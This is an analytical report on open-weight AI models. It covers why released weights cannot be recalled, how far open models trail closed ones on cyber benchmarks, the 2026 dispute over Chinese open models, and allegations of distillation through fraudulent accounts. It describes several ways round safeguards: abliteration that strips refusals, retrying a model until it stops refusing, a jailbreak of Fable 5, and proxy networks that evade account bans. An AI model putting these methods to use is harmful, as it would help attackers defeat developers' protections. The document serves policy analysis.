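A browser's maker can fix a flaw on hundreds of millions of computers because their users want the fix. Once copies of a model have spread, its developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the old one for a harmful purpose will keep it.

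Persuading most holders to delete a released model would not be enough to recall it. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9 percent of them delete it, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can supply another 10,000 people.

A company that runs a closed model on its own machines can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards after someone gets past them, and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because people can run their copies on private systems that the developer cannot see.

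Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over to its copies, but anyone with the weights can undo it. One technique, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with a refusal and removes it. Some users do not need to remove the refusals at all. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to work on exploits in ten development tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

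Some users want released weights because nobody can take them back. AISI counts this as a benefit of open models, since no provider can change or retire a model that users depend on. Users can also keep their data on their own machines.

### How one release becomes many models

People who download a model often make new ones from it. They compress it to fit on cheaper chips, fine-tune it for one subject, remove its refusals, or train it on another model's answers. Each change produces a new file, which others can change again. By the end of March 2023, less than four weeks after the leak, two well-known models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had been built from LLaMA. In 2025, s1, LIMO, OpenThinker3 and DeepSeek's distilled models all started from Qwen or Llama weights. If Alibaba had then deleted every Qwen model from its own site, their makers could have kept working from the copies they had downloaded.

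A safety test of the original model is a poor guide to these fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning can add abilities as well as remove refusals. For example, fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled the number of competition problems that s1's base model could solve.

CAISI's test shows that someone who has a model's weights needs little from its developer. CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, which gave the US government its own copy. They ran it on their own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai. They used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not significantly harmed performance.

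### How far open models trail closed ones

The developer of a closed model can control who uses its new skills. That control matters less once an open model has the same skills, and several groups have tried to measure how long open models take to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the other model's.

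Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with it under the stricter rule. But both scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so the two models probably count as level under the looser rule.

CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 91 percent.

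AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest need a decade's experience. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Evaluator | Open models tested | Skill | Months behind closed models |
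|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its findings on the subject. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months on cyber skills, so the gap had narrowed by the following summer. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer network tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls from a lack of cyber skill or a lack of persistence over a long task.

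These lags are probably underestimates. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai ranked it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test its staff had devised, which involved rewriting programs in a different programming language. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which Epoch AI cannot score if nobody outside the company has tested them.

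The gap also varies by subject. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1. On ExploitBench, where a model receives a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. In June 2026, someone who wanted a model for mathematics had little reason to pay for a closed one, but an attacker who could get around the closed model's safeguards would still have preferred it.

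All of these estimates are under a year, whereas the secret exploits Ablon and Bogart studied stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

### Kimi K3 and other open releases

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later published its weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports. It had 2.8 trillion weights, more than 40 times as many as the largest LLaMA. An opinion article from CEPA, a Washington research institute, described it as a match for Anthropic's most advanced system. US officials accused Moonshot of building it on American companies' intellectual property.

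Kimi K3 was weaker at cyberattacks than the leading closed models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But none of its 41 attempts produced an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models managed this about 20 times. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

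Kimi K3 completed the whole attack by itself in one of ten attempts, which the averages don't show. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and the model started inside it. The result still matters for security because some real companies have networks that weak, and an attacker who has the weights can try ten or a hundred times.

Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 followed in August. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos 5. It remained well behind on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, scoring 54.4 to Mythos 5's 78.0.

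Developers outside China also release weights, though not always those of their best models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it introduced the closed GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, the open model scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, in April 2026.

### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open weights

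Within days of Kimi K3's appearance, reports spread that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA). It had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. By August 2 it had 235, including OpenAI and Amazon (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

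The letter argued that open models widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and help America keep its technological lead. On safety, it argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It added that anyone can examine an open model and help to strengthen it, as programmers have long done with open-source software.

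Anthropic had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for one. He agreed that open models are harder to guard and monitor, and that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". But he argued that barring American businesses from using such models would do nothing about misuse, because those likely to launch a cyberattack or biological attack are seldom legitimate American businesses.

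He worried more that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's, and such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop rivals from distilling American models on an industrial scale, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Amodei's point about bans is hard to rebut, because an American prohibition would leave every existing copy of Kimi K3 working, and the people most important to stop would be the least likely to obey it. A ban might still slow Chinese developers' next models by reducing their revenue from American customers, but that is an argument about trade and competition. CEPA's article likewise called the ban indefensible and described the positions of Anthropic and the letter's signatories as fairly close.

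However, Amodei rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access through open release necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He thought such questions should be settled case by case, with tests before release.

Computer security offers evidence for both sides. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards prevented American models from helping the company investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view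 of a critic, Papadatos, who calls it overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about fixes that never reach the people at risk. Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### A patched flaw and the model that found it

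Early in 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for flaws. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many serious flaws as it had fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mozilla then shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148.

An intelligence service holding an exploit for one of those 22 flaws would have lost the use of it on every computer that installed the update. The update did not reduce Opus 4.6's ability to find flaws, and Anthropic could use the same model to search the next version of Firefox or any other program.

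For about four months, Anthropic could also decide who used a model this capable. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and which scored about the same on AISI's short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 might not have found the same 22 flaws, and it did worse than Opus 4.6 on the long network attack. Still, anyone with suitable computers could now run a broadly similar search, and no company could stop them.

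Such searches seem to be productive. Z.ai reports that its GLM models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

Models can also use patches to build exploits. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's open source code before users receive the finished update, and each fix reveals where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. Each would expire when users installed the update, but an attacker could spend roughly $1,000 again on the next batch of fixes.

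### What does expire in AI

A company can shut off access to a hosted model immediately. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of security partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three days later the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

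For those 19 days, the customers lost the capability completely, as if a patch had removed it. Anthropic still had the weights and lost only the right to sell access.

The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Jailbreaks closely resemble exploits because they depend on a weakness in a system that someone maintains. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained an improved classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, which now blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The change also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests than before.

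The fix blocked one way to use the skill but did not remove it from the model. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could also find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which supported its claim that the jailbreak was minor. If the result is correct, the suspension could not have kept these particular findings from an attacker.

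A jailbreak for a downloaded model doesn't expire in this way. Moonshot can train a more resistant version, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. In Ablon and Bogart's terms, such a jailbreak is immortal, although people who can remove the safeguards altogether have little use for it.

Four days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, scored 57.2 on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. Keeping such a model closed still delayed attackers' access to the strongest skills, probably by months, judging from the measured lags. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore overstated the position in June when it argued that open models had nearly caught up and that the debate about access to closed ones no longer mattered much.

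Open models lose value in a different way, as better ones replace them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that no one used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic rich. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but few businesses would choose R1 today, even though its weights still work.

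If Mozilla fixes every flaw that Opus 4.6 can detect in Firefox, an attacker who later obtains an equally good open model will find no flaws in the same code. AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. How much this time helps them depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws that models find and how many new ones programmers add in the meantime.

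Hardware more immediately limits who can become a holder. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and fits on one good gaming card. Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes even at 8 bits per weight. An H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take 20 of them. Universities, companies and governments can rent that many, but most individuals cannot run them for long.

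Individuals can instead pay someone else to run an open model. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per attempt with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These customers can still lose their accounts, but several companies can offer the same open model, so losing one account does not end access the way Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 did.

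The hardware limit also weakens over time because developers keep making smaller models more capable. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

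## 2025 and 2026: accusations of unauthorized distillation

As Chinese models came within months of the best American ones, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of training on American models' answers without permission. Distillation is routine, and is unauthorized only when it breaks the terms or access rules of the teacher model's owner. Some accusers also claim that Chinese models owe most of their recent progress to unauthorized distillation. There is fairly good evidence that it happened on a large scale, but the evidence about how much it helped is poor.

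### OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within days OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained the model on answers from OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of this, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Sacks did not make the evidence public.

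DeepSeek responded in its R1 paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained many of them. Users noticed that R1 sometimes wrote like ChatGPT, but it could have picked this up either from deliberate distillation or from the ChatGPT text that people had posted all over the web by 2025. R1's reasoning is harder to explain as a copy, because OpenAI hid o1's full traces and DeepSeek's experiment with an older Qwen model did not use them.

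OpenAI repeated the charge on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the House committee on China. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of disguising its access to them. In a passage quoted by the online journal Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". This was more specific than anything OpenAI or Sacks had said a year earlier, but even if DeepSeek employees wrote such code, that would not show which DeepSeek model, if any, was trained on the answers it collected.

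### Anthropic's 16 million exchanges

That month, Google reported that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests in an attempt to clone it, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The most detailed account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy organisation SCSP, adds Anthropic's June allegation that Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

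| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills the requests aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

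MiniMax accounted for almost 80 percent of the exchanges in the February disclosure, while DeepSeek, the most famous of the accused companies, accounted for less than 1 percent.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Individual accounts need not look unusual. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

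In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. Reasoning written afterwards may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but a student model can learn from it as it would from any other reasoning trace. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

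Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published plans. Other companies saw some of the same customers on their own services. Investigators use this kind of evidence to attribute cyberattacks, and there is a fair amount of it. But outsiders have not checked the logs, and the totals depend on Anthropic's judgement of which requests were for distillation, so SCSP labels the counts as allegations by the provider.

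### The White House memorandum

The accusation became government policy on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, signed NSTM-4, a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, work with them on defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

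According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios also conceded in the memorandum that the copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American models. This agrees with most of the experiments on student models and is a more modest claim than some officials made later in the year.

The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions, but said that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company's models, and that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies targeted for distillation.

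### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot denied the charge and attributed the model to its own innovations.

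*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusations political and reckless. It also reports a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15.

Xian's dates leave out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before Anthropic suspended it. Counting them, the model was available for about 18 days, spread over five weeks, before Kimi K3 appeared.

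That is far too short a time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so most of the work on Kimi K3 must have come before Fable 5's release, and Kimi K3 cannot simply be a copy of Fable 5. But it is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and fine-tune on them, which could have improved Kimi K3 in the last weeks of training. At the daily rate that Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, 15 days would yield 9.6 million exchanges, while DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

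Kimi K3's scores do not show whether it was distilled from Fable 5 either. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A student model can beat its teacher on some tests, as phi-4 did, and two independently trained models would also each win some.

### The September advisory

On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Kratsios had. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Fable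 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies also listed the teacher models each company had used, which makes part of their account possible to check. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. These are the release dates of ten of the listed teachers:

| Listed teacher | Public release | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
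|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

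The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so "R1 and V3" may refer to whole families. It released a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 in March, August and December. If so, DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 to train the May version of R1. But it could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 only for the last versions of V3, well after mid-2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

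The error weakens the advisory as an explanation of R1, though DeepSeek may well have distilled all of these models at some point. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only listed teachers that certainly existed when DeepSeek released R1. Neither writes long reasoning traces, and R1 was far better at mathematics than GPT-4o. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the one model whose traces would have been an obvious source.

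The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers of MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after M2 came out. MiniMax released an updated M2 in December, so the agencies may again have used the name loosely. The teachers listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone download it and use it commercially, so Moonshot would not have needed false accounts to distill it.

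The agencies also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it excludes the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $150,000, less than 3 percent of the $5.6 million. But producing equally good answers without a teacher model would have cost DeepSeek far more.

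### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters looked for evidence in Chinese developers' own writing. Its first review covered more than 80 papers and patents by researchers with military links, many of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports the results.

The clearest case comes from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and trained a Chinese model on them. That model runs entirely inside military networks. The unit thus gained a small capability that OpenAI could not take back by closing an account. At the North University of China, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models,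 to produce training examples for a program that monitors social media.

In other cases in the review, researchers used distillation to compress models, shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone and a target-recognition model to run on naval hardware. Hinton and colleagues developed distillation for this purpose, and AsiaOne names no American teacher model for either case. Counting such papers shows that Chinese military laboratories use distillation widely, but not how much they took from American companies.

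The second review, in November, covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes several of the projects. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba's researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller versions of the company's Qwen model. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model that coordinates agents on programming problems.

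These papers are better evidence than logs in one respect, because the researchers name both the teacher and the student. But most of the projects were small or specialised, and the teachers were old by 2026. The papers show that distillation from American models has become ordinary practice in Chinese research and industry, but they provide little evidence about how Moonshot or Z.ai trained their best models. In its documents, the government encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell companies to distill American models.

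### From queries sent to ability gained

An American company's logs record who sent a request, when, and what came back, but not how the customer used the answers. The customer may have trained a model on all of them, discarded most, or used them only to compare its own model with Claude. The agencies reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for ordinary programming work.

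To measure how much the teacher's answers contributed, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with them and once without, and compare the results. Gunasekar, Guo and others did versions of this for small models. Nobody outside Moonshot could do it for Kimi K3, because they would need the rest of the training data and the base model from before fine-tuning.

Even in a perfect experiment, the measured effect of Claude's answers would depend on what they were compared with. Suppose a model scores 50 without any teacher's answers, 66 with answers from the best open model, and 70 with Claude's. Claude's answers added 20 points compared with having no teacher, which measures how much of the model's skill came from Claude. But if Anthropic cut off access, the developer could use the open model's answers instead and would lose only 4 points.

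Open models are becoming better substitutes for American models as teachers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, suggests that open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones because developers can modify and experiment with them, and a developer that uses them does not need to query Claude or GPT. Any one teacher's advantage also fades. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from February 2026, judged Claude unusually valuable then because no other model matched Opus 4.6 as an agent, but expected Claude to stand out less within months.

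The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to its value. The s1 team gained little by training on 59,000 traces instead of 1,000 well-chosen ones. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been more valuable than MiniMax's 13 million if DeepSeek chose them better. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions, concede that answers from a rival's model can interact unpredictably with the rest of the training data and do not always improve the new model.

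MiniMax's conduct is the best sign in the logs that the answers were useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Such a quick change suggests that MiniMax expected to gain something important, though what it actually gained may have been different.

### How much distillation contributed

The three agencies gave the highest estimate, inferring it from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. This reasoning is weak because scale measures the effort a company put into collecting answers. An American official who knew of talks with Chinese regulators in July told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms,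 data and model design.

Anthropic's position is somewhat more moderate. In February it wrote, without giving figures, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. In a later essay, it credited Chinese laboratories with world-class talent and wrote that they had stayed close to the frontier through both distillation and loopholes in chip export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that distillation can bring a rival within a few months of the frontier but not level with it.

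Reuters concluded more narrowly that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but helps developers preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models. Kratsios conceded something similar in April. The conclusion is also compatible with Amodei's view, because a model can lack some of its teacher's skills and still be only a few months behind.

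Sceptics accept that distillation works but deny that it explains much of Chinese AI progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that answers from frontier models are an excellent and efficient way to give a new model its first reasoning skills, but are far from the main source of that progress. He doubts that losing them would hamper Chinese companies massively. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that the loss would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

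Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models give the sceptics some support. SCSP puts the gap between the best models from each country on Epoch AI's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or just after the alleged campaigns began, and the gap then widened while they continued. However, the agencies date the campaigns from "at least" late 2024, so earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

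American companies made distillation harder in the autumn of 2026, which offered a rough test of its importance. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November as planned. One anonymous source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, access to American models' answers affected the schedule of a flagship model more than Beren's argument would suggest. But in the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and claims that it performs as well as models three or four times as large. The GLM-5.5 delay was a matter of weeks, it had several possible causes, and only one source linked it to distillation. It is consistent with distillation being useful to Z.ai, but does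 not show that distillation is the core of the company's work.

Judging by the record as a whole, distillation probably saved these companies months of work and a good deal of money on particular skills, especially coding and agentic tasks, while their base models, engineering and reinforcement learning accounted for most of their systems' other capabilities.

### China's reply and American distillation

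China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory on September 9. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In private, at the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended the technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to the American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

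In July, the ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, clearly has. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the company pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

This example only partly supports the charge of a double standard. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts and hid nothing. Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts and violations of its terms, but acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate method. American officials have often blurred this distinction by describing distillation itself as theft.

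A better case for a double standard concerns the data that American companies took from others. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that news organisations, artists and other creators are suing these companies for allegedly training on their work without permission or payment. A company that defends such training as fair but forbids rivals to train on its own models' answers is relying on the difference between material on the open web and a service used under contract. That difference is real in law, but people whose work went into the models understandably find it unpersuasive.

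If the accusations are true, a Chinese model may have acquired a skill from a closed American model, and an American developer may then have lawfully obtained that skill through the Chinese model's published weights. Sequoia notes that American developers cannot lawfully obtain such skills directly, because American companies also forbid their American rivals to train on their outputs.

### Whether unauthorized distillation is unlawful

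Distillation is not illegal in itself. Whether a particular campaign broke the law depends on how the company got the model's answers and what it took.

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid this use without permission. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A proxy service that opened the accounts may have breached Anthropic's terms, but a company that bought the answers from the proxy may never have agreed to them. Breach of contract is also not in itself a crime. The usual remedies are closing the account and suing for damages, which an American company would find hard to collect from a company in China.

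Copyright offers less help. The experts who criticised Kratsios pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. American law requires a human author, and text that a model writes by itself has none. A user who contributes enough creative work to an answer may have some rights in it, but OpenAI's terms assign any such rights to the customer, so OpenAI would not be the one to enforce them.

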